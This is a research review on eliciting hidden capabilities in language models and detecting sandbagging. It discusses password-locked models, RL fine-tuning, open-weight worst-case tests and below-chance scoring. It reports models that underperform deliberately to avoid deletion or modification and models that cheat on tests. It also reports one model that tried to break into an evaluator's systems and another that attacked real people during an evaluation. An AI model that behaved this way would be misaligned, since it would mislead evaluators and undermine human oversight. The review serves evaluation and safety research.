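Later researchers made the ability harder to recover by adding circuit-breaking to password-locked models (*The Elicitation Game*, 2025). Ordinary password-locking trains only the model's output to change when the password is absent. Circuit-breaking also trains its internal activity to change, as *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) explains.

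*The Elicitation Game* compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it answers. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability of both kinds of locked model, but steering did not. Combining methods helped. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's ability.

An evaluator who had tried these methods only on multiple-choice questions might have concluded that prompting was enough. The same paper recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators can do it.

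Success on an easy lock is also poor evidence that a method will work on a hard one. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that if almost any method can unlock a model, a success mainly shows that the lock was weak. Its own models get extra training meant to stop prompting and further training from unlocking them. But strengthening a lock can damage the ability it hides. Unless researchers check that the ability survived, they may blame an elicitation method for failing to recover an ability the model has lost.

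### How natural failures may differ

A password lock follows a simple rule, and a few examples may be enough to override it. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that a natural failure may depend on context in much more complicated ways. They had also trained their models to do the hidden task well, which may have made the ability unusually easy to bring out. A model that has never used an ability in that form might need far more training to show it.

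RL may also have worked better in these experiments than it would elsewhere. The locked model imitated a weak model's genuine attempts at the task, so some of its answers were correct. A model that never attempts the task, or always makes the same early mistake, would give RL no correct answers to reward.

Evaluators also learn little about partial abilities from locked models. A real model may know nine of the ten steps of an attack, and training that teaches it the tenth also reveals the nine it already knew. Greenblatt and colleagues did not model a developer that deliberately makes its model resist fine-tuning.

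The experiments support the limited conclusion that if a model has a complete ability, and evaluators have a few good demonstrations it can imitate, ordinary fine-tuning will probably bring the ability out unless something is actively resisting it.

### Measuring how much training a success takes

If an ability is already present, a very small change to the model should be enough to bring it out. In 2025, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* tested this by training only small, randomly chosen sets of a model's weights. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

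At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 200 bytes, about as much as two or three sentences of text. That is far too little to store a new skill, but it could be enough to select one the model already has. Ten thousand parameters hold up to 20 kilobytes, or roughly 3,000 words, which is enough for some useful new facts. Success after fine-tuning only 100 parameters is therefore much better evidence of a latent ability than success after fine-tuning 10,000.

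Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring the information that a model absorbs in training. Before the model trains on each example, they record how surprising it finds the correct answer. If the model gives that answer probability p, the surprise is −log₂ p bits. They add these up and subtract the surprise that would remain if the finished model saw the same number of new examples:

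excess description length = (total surprise during training) − n × (average surprise after training),

where n is the number of training examples.

Suppose two models answer questions with four options, and both start by guessing. A guess gives the right answer a probability of 25%, so the surprise is 2 bits. After 100 examples, both have an average surprise of 0.1 bits per question, but they get there differently:

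| | Total surprise during training | 100 × final surprise | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise drops to 0.1 after one example | 11.9 bits | 10 bits | 1.9 bits |
| Surprise falls steadily over 100 examples | 105 bits | 10 bits | 95 bits |

The model in the first row probably only needed to learn what kind of answer the evaluators wanted. Donoway and colleagues give the example of "What is 2 + 2?", for which "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem" are all correct answers. One example can show which kind to give. The model in the second row seems to have learned much more from the data.

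When a task has many separate parts, teaching it to a model can take a long time to improve performance. If a hacking task draws on 50 techniques and each training example shows one at random, it takes about 225 examples on average to see them all. Until then, the model will keep encountering techniques it hasn't learned. Donoway and colleagues expect each example to help more as training approaches full coverage, whereas a latent ability gains most from the first few.

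On their measure, quickly learning the required answer format can look like elicitation, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself. Even a dangerous skill adds little to the average if it matters in only 1% of test cases. The result also depends on the training method.

*Bits That Count*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, applied the measure to several families of models. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. Sometimes a single example was enough to bring out an ability. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

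This is good evidence that evaluators can often tell afterwards why training succeeded, but it doesn't help them much when training fails. If a model's answers are as surprising at the end of training as at the start, the excess is near zero whether the model lacked the ability or the training failed to reveal it.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Researchers who use RL to improve reasoning have disagreed about the same question. If RL only makes existing successes more frequent, a model that improves under RL must already have had the ability. Evaluators could then estimate what the model would be able to do after RL by giving the original model many attempts.

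Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found evidence for this view in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RL-trained models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem.

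At least some of the base models' successes came from sound reasoning rather than lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 of the hardest problems that a base model solved in a school mathematics benchmark, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also found that a base model assigned high probability to the solutions its RL-trained version wrote. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, let a model solve problems that the base model did not solve even with many attempts.

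*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) adds support for the view that fine-tuning reveals an ability the model already has. It used a better way of choosing among a base model's possible outputs, with no additional training. This nearly matched RL on the kinds of tasks used in the RL training, and sometimes beat it on others.

But RL can sometimes do more than reveal an ability. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model solved none of 100 test problems from one family, even with 128 attempts at each. After RL in several stages, it solved all of them. Given the 12,800 failures, we can be 95% confident that the model's average success rate on those problems before RL was below about 0.02% per attempt. For most practical purposes the ability was new, though RL may only have made a very rare success more frequent.

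The training method also matters. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found that models trained with ordinary RL solved slightly fewer problems on average than their base models when both had 256 attempts. It argues that a suitable curriculum can extend a model's reasoning capacity beyond that of its base model.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a good explanation for the conflicting results. What RL can do depends on whether the model already knows the separate steps of a task and whether it ever combines them correctly.

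To test this, Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applying both in turn to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. All three models performed each operation almost perfectly on its own, but none solved any of 150 problems that combined the two, with 64 attempts at each problem.

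Qu then gave all three models the same RL training. Two did not improve. The third, Gemma-3-1B, raised its single-attempt success rate from 0% to 48%. Qu later found that, before RL, Gemma had solved combined problems in the training set on six of 2,000 prompts, with 64 attempts at each. Those few successes seem to have given RL enough to reinforce.

A hundred worked examples of combined problems made a large difference for the two models that had gained nothing from RL. With these examples, one of the two, Qwen3-1.7B, scored 6% before RL and 45% after it. A failed RL run can therefore simply mean that the model never found a complete solution, even if it knew every step.

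Testing the steps separately can mislead evaluators too. Qu taught some models the second operation only as part of combined problems. After 300 examples, these models sometimes used it correctly in combined problems but almost never when asked to perform it alone. An evaluator who tested only the isolated operation would have concluded that the models couldn't do it.

*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) challenges the assumption that a model can learn through RL from any example on which it sometimes earns a reward. Whether RL teaches an ability or reveals it matters little for an upper bound on what the model can do. A model's failure under one RL method is weak evidence that it would fail under others, particularly those that start with demonstrations.

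### OpenAI's attempt at a worst case

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, suitable data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

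They first used RL to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero. They then trained it in biology or hacking. The biology training included web browsing and laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for the model to find. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept professional-level ones for the final test.

The biology training raised scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. The model surpassed the expert baseline on long written questions about biological threats but still scored below the baseline at finding errors in protocols, even though the training targeted that weakness. It beat OpenAI's o3 model on only one of the four main biology tests, by one point.

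After the hacking training, scores on professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks that required a series of linked steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Neither training on a stronger model's successful solutions nor having the model choose among several possible next steps raised scores by more than four percentage points.

Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the remaining failures to weak general skills as an agent. The model managed its time badly, misused tools, guessed when it should have kept working, and abandoned promising approaches. Even after training with a browser, 74% of the time it didn't try to browse. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that training on hacking added little, because OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work as an agent.

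OpenAI concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached the company's "High" capability level in either area. In biology, a model at that level would give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

The experiment is much better evidence than a test of the released model, which refused many of the biology questions. It supports a bound on what an attacker could get with similar methods. The bound is weaker for attackers with better scaffolds, which can often make up for a model's bad time management and misuse of tools. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple and that the training data included no previously unknown flaws in real software.

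The zeros in the simulated networks are especially hard to interpret because the test had no positive control, meaning a model known to have the skill. Wallace and colleagues expected that a human professional could solve all of those tasks, but no model in the comparison did so without hints.

METR (2025) reviewed an early version of OpenAI's method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR suggested training on biology tasks more like the protocol test and asked for data that distinguished refusals from inability. The protocol test was important because o3, which OpenAI considered close to the "High" level, had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests that METR considered. OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance but didn't share them, so outsiders can't tell how much lower the scores would have had to be to change the decision.

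METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and considered only improvements that OpenAI could make in 14 business days. It also didn't assess what would happen if someone with more resources, such as a biology start-up, retrained the model and published the result.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and withheld knowledge

Training a model to refuse suppresses an ability but may not remove it. In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot tried to keep some cybersecurity ability from developing in Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before publishing the model's weights, it removed cybersecurity-related material from the training data and RL tasks, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report citing Reuters.

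On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, while a version without these restrictions scored 90.5%. The restrictions doubled the failure rate, but the model still passed most of the test. The previous model had scored only 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). General programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to preserve, probably accounts for much of the remaining ability.

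It is also unclear how much knowledge the model really lacks. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) infers from the models' similar sizes that K3.1 Pro uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, K3.1 Pro may have kept knowledge of hacking from Kimi K3's pre-training, and a little fine-tuning might bring that knowledge out.

Even if the knowledge is missing, the score of 81% bounds only what the model can do without it. Much writing about hacking is public, so an attacker could retrain the model on some of the missing material. How much protection the restriction offers depends on how much data and computing it would take to return to 90.5%, which Moonshot could estimate by fine-tuning the restricted model on increasing amounts of the removed material. The restriction would offer little protection if ten examples restored the score, but a need for months of training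 would stop many amateurs, though perhaps not a state.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is another reason to measure this. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the model's pre-training data and roughly halved the amount of some other biology data. Yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data hadn't been reduced in the same way. Wallace and colleagues therefore doubted that attackers would gain much quickly by adding biology data, but conceded that restoring the filtered documents might help. They didn't retrain the model on those documents, so their comparison can't show whether it would.

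### When failure after training is strong evidence

As Redwood Research argued, evaluators need a training signal that reliably penalises underperformance. If they use demonstrations, they should choose ones the model can imitate. With RL, they should check that the model earned some rewards in training. If it never did, the run shows little about its ability, and they should add demonstrations, easier tasks or credit for partial solutions before trying again.

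The training tasks also need to use the same skills as the test without being near-copies of it. A model trained on cryptography puzzles may fail to break into a network because it never learned to keep track of several machines. Evaluators can check whether the model improved on new tasks of the kind it trained on. If it improved on those but not on the test, the training may have missed a skill that the test requires. If it improved on neither, the training may have failed.

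Finally, evaluators should run the same training on a positive control that doesn't show its skill at first, and on a model that lacks the skill. Together, the two controls help to interpret the result:

| Model that has the skill | Model that lacks it | If the tested model fails | If the tested model succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers | Still fails | It probably lacks the skill | It probably had the skill |
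| Recovers | Learns it | It probably lacks the skill and is hard to teach | It may have had the skill or learned it |
| Still fails | Still fails | The training may be too weak to tell | It probably had the skill |

For a bound on what attackers can do, training strong enough to teach the skill is an advantage, since attackers may teach it too.

One successful control can't establish how reliable the training is. Even if it recovers the skill in all 20 control models, the true recovery rate could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an evaluator who gave the tested model a 50% chance of having the skill should lower that to about 12% if the training fails to recover it. With 60 successes in 60 controls, the same calculation gives about 5%. These figures apply only if the skill is about as hard to recover from the controls as it would be from the tested model. Evaluators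 should therefore include circuit-broken and other hard-to-unlock models among the controls, after confirming that each can still do the task with its password.

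## Whether models fail tests on purpose

The earlier hacking example assumed that 10% of the models able to hack would fail the test on purpose. That figure was only an illustration. Anyone who wants to defend a real one has to answer three questions separately:

1. Can a model underperform selectively when someone tells it to?
2. Does it do so unprompted when it has a reason?
3. Did it do so on a given test?

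A model may be able to fail a test on purpose but have no tendency to do so, and a model that failed one test on purpose may have failed the next because it couldn't do the task. Writing about AI often ignores these differences. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told models what score to aim for on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and compared the results with the models' normal scores. It concludes that several commercial models show "pronounced sandbagging behavior" and that current evaluation methods may encourage models to hide what they can do. But a model that scores 40% because its prompt asked for 40% is obeying the prompt. Models that followed instructions better also sandbagged more readily, as one would expect if the experiment measured obedience.

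### Failing on instruction

The founding study, *AI Sandbagging* by van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while answering other questions normally, and the models did so. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) recounts that one prompt told the model to give a wrong answer whenever a correct one might provide dangerous information. The model readily gave the right answer under a neutral prompt, so it had the knowledge.

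Van der Weij and colleagues also trained password-locked models that hid such knowledge. Although the training used synthetic questions, the models hid it on a real benchmark too. Models could also aim for a chosen score, but training one to imitate a weaker model's results worked only moderately well.

This study showed that a model can deliberately fail some tests without lowering all its other scores, so normal results on general tests don't show that a low score on dangerous questions reflects the model's real ability. In every case, though, people had decided that the model should fail. The trained models are most relevant to the risk that a dishonest developer could use the same method to get a dangerous model past a regulator.

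Some experiments give the model a reason to fail and tell it how. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), the prompt warns the model that its developer will delete its weights if it shows advanced knowledge of biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. It adds that the model can avoid this by giving incorrect answers, and names one. The experiment tested whether the model's written reasoning mentions the threat. Because the prompt suggests answering incorrectly, a wrong answer is poor evidence that a model would think of failing by itself.

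The most informative experiment of this kind, in *Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026), varied how much the model believed about the test. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6 played a data-analysis assistant whose only goal was to help as many users as possible. According to its system prompt, developers modify any version that scores highly on a dangerous-capability test, and the modified version can no longer help anyone. The prompt told Kimi to underperform covertly on such tests and use its full ability on everything else.

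Kimi then received ordinary data-analysis questions, some with a note presenting them as part of a test for research sabotage. According to the note, Kimi had already answered ten questions correctly, ten was the limit, and it needed to score low on this one. Haroen and colleagues counted a question as sandbagged only if Kimi got it right without the note and wrong with it, and a second model that read Kimi's reasoning judged the error deliberate.

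Kimi often doubted the note and answered honestly. So the researchers fine-tuned it on invented documents that described the test and its consequences as real, and then repeated the experiment.

| Condition | Sandbagged before fine-tuning | Sandbagged after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0% | 0% |
| Question with the note | 43% | 96% |
| Six variants of the scenario and note | 47% | 86% |

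The goal, the plan and the secrecy came from the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that Kimi would sandbag unprompted. But the prompt was the same before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning seems to have changed whether Kimi believed a high score would have consequences, and this belief roughly doubled the rate. Haroen and colleagues can't fully exclude that the training also made Kimi more willing to fail when it saw the note, but the zeros in the first row rule out a general habit of giving wrong answers.

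### Failing without instruction

In December 2024, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke and colleagues). In one test, a model with the goal of advancing human progress through mathematical research was given arithmetic problems and learned that scoring above 50% would prevent its deployment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 34% right under this condition, compared with 99% when high scores were encouraged. *Lessons from a Chimp* notes that the model in this test sometimes stated outright in its reasoning that it had to underperform.

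Apollo gave the models a goal that failing would serve and put the threat where they would find it, but did not tell them to fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also underperformed in some runs without that goal, which Apollo attributed to a wish to be helpful that the model had acquired in training. This is the clearest early evidence that a model can have its own motive for failing, although the prompt still contained the threat. The models are now very old, and the result is mainly of historical interest.

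Later models have behaved similarly under similar pressure. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. GPT-5 was deceptive less often than OpenAI's earlier o3 model across Apollo's tests. The wording of the goal made a large difference, and the strongest versions told the model that it had only one goal. The sandbagging rate in such a test therefore depends partly on how strongly the prompt emphasizes the goal, so an evaluator can't assume the same rate in a test without such a prompt.

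GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, tried to game one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, but in about 70% of the samples where it did so, it was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring, according to the news site Forkast. That figure measures how often the model misunderstood the test and is little evidence of how often it failed on purpose. It does suggest that a model may do badly because it pursues the wrong strategy. In *Scheming research*, a list of its assessments, Apollo reports no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with.

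All these tests gave the model a reason to fail. AISI had found no evidence of spontaneous sandbagging by the end of 2025, although models could sandbag when prompted, according to the law firm CMS in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Before building their own sandbagger, Haroen and colleagues looked for natural examples of a related behaviour, in which a model behaves well only because it suspects oversight. They gave 13 open-weight reasoning models obvious tests in which misbehaving would avert a threat such as decommissioning. None showed this behaviour. The models either declined to misbehave out of honesty or misbehaved while acknowledging that it was a test.

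This is reassuring only to the extent that the searches would have found sandbagging if it had occurred. In the cases from 2024 and 2025, models often wrote their plans down, which made detection easy, but that may not last. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions alongside its alignment results that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

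A model could also underperform without planning to, because of a fault in its training. For example, a developer might train a helpful-only version by penalising open refusals, and the model may learn to give vague or wrong answers instead. Its score would be too low for much the same reason as before, but a monitor would find no plan in its reasoning.

Evidence about sandbagging on safety work is separate from evidence about hiding dangerous abilities. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* distinguishes hiding a dangerous ability to avoid restrictions from holding back effort on tasks such as security review or alignment research. Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on sabotage risks likewise lists "diffuse sandbagging" on safety research as a separate route to harm. A model might do either without the other. For instance, poor work on a security review could leave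 a flaw to exploit later, while a low score on a hacking test could keep the developer from adding safeguards.

### Knowing that it is a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it. In December 2026, UK AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The findings accompany AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and the figure appears in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. According to the same article, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

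A model has to recognise tests to fail on purpose only when it is being tested. If it suspected a test in 5% of test cases, it could use this strategy in at most 5% of them. At 96%, there is almost no such limit, so evaluators can no longer argue that the model wouldn't know when to fail.

This doesn't show that the model failed on purpose in any of those cases. An honest model as perceptive as Mythos 5.2 would consider the same possibility about as often, so the 96% figure can't be used to distinguish an honest model from one that fails deliberately. Considering a possibility is also weaker than believing it. The figure also comes from alignment evaluations, which test how a model behaves when it could do something wrong. Recognising such an evaluation gives a model a reason to behave well, which is very different from a reason to miss a flag.

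There is better evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour, though the direction varies. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes adding one line to the start of a prompt, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one environment, and it measured cheating rather than hidden ability. Still, a model that avoids a shortcut because it thinks it is being tested may score lower.

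In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But it reported little about how the awareness changed those choices, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The 43% figure can't support a claim about sandbagging without evidence of which way the awareness shifted the choices.

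Models that were aware of being tested have often tried harder on capability tests. Claude Opus 4.6 searched online for the answers to BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, and tried to decrypt the test data, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a security incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during one of AISI's hacking evaluations. In simulated replications, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the test and attacked anyway, so it wasn't hiding its ability to hack.

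Evaluators should be careful about feeling reassured when a model rarely mentions tests. GPT-5.6 Sol was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to write that it knew it was in a test. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that this may mean the model is less aware of tests, or that it no longer puts its awareness into words.

### What training rewards

The main reason to expect models to try is that developers train them to succeed. Reinforcement learning rewards correct solutions, so it would tend to remove a habit of failing on purpose. This argument is strongest for tasks that resemble the training tasks, as many programming and hacking tests do. It is weaker for questions about pathogens, because training may have rewarded the model for withholding the answers.

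Recent models have gone to great lengths to score well. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating so often that discarding those attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks 71 hours long, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but didn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. In one of AISI's hacking tests, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The test measured a dangerous capability, and the impossible task would have given a sandbagging model an easy excuse to give up.

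Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured how training affects what a model tries to please. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, before any safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. The documents taught one copy that its grader (the system that scores its answers) preferred a certain coding style while its developer preferred the opposite, and taught the other copy the reverse.

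The "grader gap" is the difference in how often the two copies use the style. If the first copy uses it in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap near zero.

The gap grew from the early to the late versions of o3, while preferences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. As a check, Højmark and colleagues measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in scoring. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. So reinforcement learning seems to have made o3 more inclined to follow its grader's apparent preferences. Højmark and colleagues expect this tendency to grow as developers do more reinforcement learning.

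A model like this would try on most tests, because graders usually reward correct answers, but it would fail if it expected the grader to reward failure. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a model for a random odd number, while a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. Similarly, a file stating that safe models score below 50% on a hacking test could lower the score of a model that seeks only approval. The model might also guess wrong about what the grader rewards. For example, it might mistake a set of questions about dangerous chemicals for a test of caution and give wrong answers to earn approval.

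Much depends on how far ahead the model's aims reach. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward in the current episode, and argues that several neighbouring motives are at least about as plausible. Suppose that capturing a flag is worth 1 to a model, that losing some of its abilities would cost it L, and that it puts the chance of the flag leading to that loss at q. Failing pays if

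q × L > 1.

A model that cares only about the current episode has an L of zero, so it always tries. If L is 5, the model fails on purpose once q exceeds 20%. Language models don't literally do this calculation, but it fits what happened to Kimi, whose instructions gave it a large L and whose fine-tuning raised q.

A model with a goal that extends beyond the current episode can have reason to try hard on one test and fail the next on purpose. For example, a model whose goal is to be released has reason to do well on an ordinary programming benchmark, because a poor score might lead its developer to choose another model. It also has reason to do badly on a test for biological weapons capabilities, because a high score might delay the release. Strong effort on the first test is therefore limited evidence of effort on the second.

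### What probability an evaluator could defend

An evaluator needs to estimate how likely a current model is to hide an ability it has by deliberately failing tasks. No study has measured this directly, so the estimates below are judgements. They apply to a current frontier model with no known history of sandbagging.

| What the model perceives | Chance of deliberate failure |
|---|---|
| An ordinary task on which a high score is welcome | Below 1% |
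| A dangerous-capability test, with no consequences mentioned | About 5% (2–10%) |
| A stated threat to the model if it scores highly | 10–30% |
| A stated threat, and a goal or instruction that favours failing | Perhaps 40% or more |

The figure for ordinary tasks is based on the training incentive and on how often models cheat to raise their scores. Even Kimi, which was told to sandbag on dangerous tests, never did so on questions without the note.

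On a recognisable test for hacking or biological weapons, a model doesn't need a note to infer that a high score may bring restrictions, because developers publish their safety rules. If there is a 90% chance that the model makes this inference and a 5% chance that it would then prefer to fail, the chance of both is 4.5%. The 5% figure is the doubtful one. The absence of spontaneous cases and the determined effort in AISI's hacking tests both suggest a low value, but the record is too short to support 1% by itself. Even if the 13 open-weight models were a random sample and none had hidden anything, the 95% upper limit on the share of such models that fake good behaviour would be about 21%. An estimate of 5% would lower the chance that a failing model can hack, in the earlier example, from 12.7% to about 9%.

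When the prompt states a threat, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's arithmetic results are a reason to put the estimate for deliberate failure well above 5%. The estimated range stays below the rates in the most extreme experiments because many models ignore such threats or suspect a trap. When the prompt also gives the model a goal, the 43% figure for Kimi is a better guide than any general argument, though another model could easily differ.

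The estimated probability that a model fails on purpose should depend on the stakes the model perceives, which may differ from the real ones. A note made a harmless data-analysis question look like a high-stakes test to Kimi, and a dangerous task might look like routine programming. Evaluators can therefore lower the probability somewhat by keeping score thresholds and release decisions out of every file the model can read. If the model recognises the subject, though, this won't lower the probability to that of an ordinary task. To defend an estimate of 1% for a biological-weapons test, evaluators would need evidence about how that model behaved on that test.

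## Whether deliberate failures can be told from real ones

Evaluators' access to a model determines which tests for sandbagging they can run. An outside tester may see only the model's answers, while someone with the weights can also retrain the model or study its internal activity. For most of these tests, nobody knows how often a sandbagging model would go undetected.

### Scores below chance

Person-fit statistics need only a record of passes and failures. So does an older method that psychologists use to catch people who fake memory loss or deafness. The examiner asks multiple-choice questions, and the person has to answer every one. Someone who really can't remember will guess and score close to chance. Someone who scores far lower has probably recognised right answers and avoided them.

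The binomial distribution gives the probability that a guesser gets exactly k of n questions right:

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where p is the chance that a single guess is right. Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020), in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, work through a hearing test with 20 questions and four options each. A guesser gets five right on average. The chance of getting none right is 0.3%, and the chance of getting exactly one right is 2.1%. A score of zero or one therefore comes from guessing only 2.4% of the time. Two is not low enough to be suspicious, because a guesser scores two or less 9.1% of the time.

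Tests with more options per question need more questions to distinguish deliberate failure from guessing. If the examiner accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, even a score of zero isn't enough to distinguish them unless the test has at least five questions with two options each, 11 with four, or 29 with ten.

A score below chance doesn't prove that anyone meant to fail. Steffens and colleagues warn that faulty equipment or a systematic mistake by the listener can also cause one. In an AI evaluation, an answer key shifted by one letter would give a knowledgeable, honest model a score near zero. Questions built around common misconceptions could also push an honest model below chance.

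A normal score on a forced choice test is weak evidence of honesty. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reviews laboratory studies in which these tests caught 40% to 60% of people who were faking and cleared about 95% of those who weren't. Around 45% to 50% of the fakers guessed how the test worked and deliberately mixed right and wrong answers.

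Orthey and colleagues looked for other signs of faking in 73 students who pretended to be red-green colour-blind by mixing right and wrong answers. The students had to pick the green square 100 times. In the standard version, their total scores looked like guessing, but they switched between right and wrong answers somewhat too often, as people usually do when they try to be random. In another version, the squares varied in transparency. Because they misjudged what a colour-blind person would find difficult, 27.8% of the students gave answers that depended significantly on how clear the colours were, compared with 5% of simulated colour-blind people.

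Evaluators can't apply the below-chance test to the 50 hacking tasks, because nobody captures a flag by guessing and so no score is below chance. They could add multiple-choice questions, such as which of four functions contains a flaw. A score well above chance would show that the model knew something about such flaws, and a score well below chance would suggest the same. Only a score near chance would be consistent with ignorance, but a model could also produce that score deliberately.

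### Models that favour certain positions

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried the method on three small language models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini). Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, so chance accuracy was 10%. Cacioli prompted the models to underperform deliberately and act like a much weaker model.

None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction, giving the same answer as before on 61% to 89% of questions. Llama's scores fell, but it favored two options rather than avoiding the right answers. It chose E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1% of the time, wherever the right answer was. On physics questions whose right answer was E, it scored 32.7 percentage points higher than before.

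With a different prompt, which instructed the models to choose the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's score dropped to 2.4% in economics and Phi's to 3.0% in two subjects. So these two models could avoid right answers when given exact instructions, but they didn't treat "deliberately underperform" as an instruction to do that.

Llama's preference for E and F might have come from how the benchmark orders its options. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this by shifting each question's ten options by a random number of places. If Llama was choosing particular wrong answers, the letters it chose should have changed as those answers moved.

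Overall, Llama chose E about as often in the new order (49.9% of questions) as in the original (51.2%). In the new order, it got 72.1% of questions right when the right answer was at E but only 4.3% when it was at A. Its normal score was 38.0%. When the model was trying, the new order had almost no effect on its accuracy.

The result for individual questions was less clear. Llama gave the same letter in both orders only 37.3% of the time, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set in advance for showing that it was following position. The content of the options still influenced which questions got an E.

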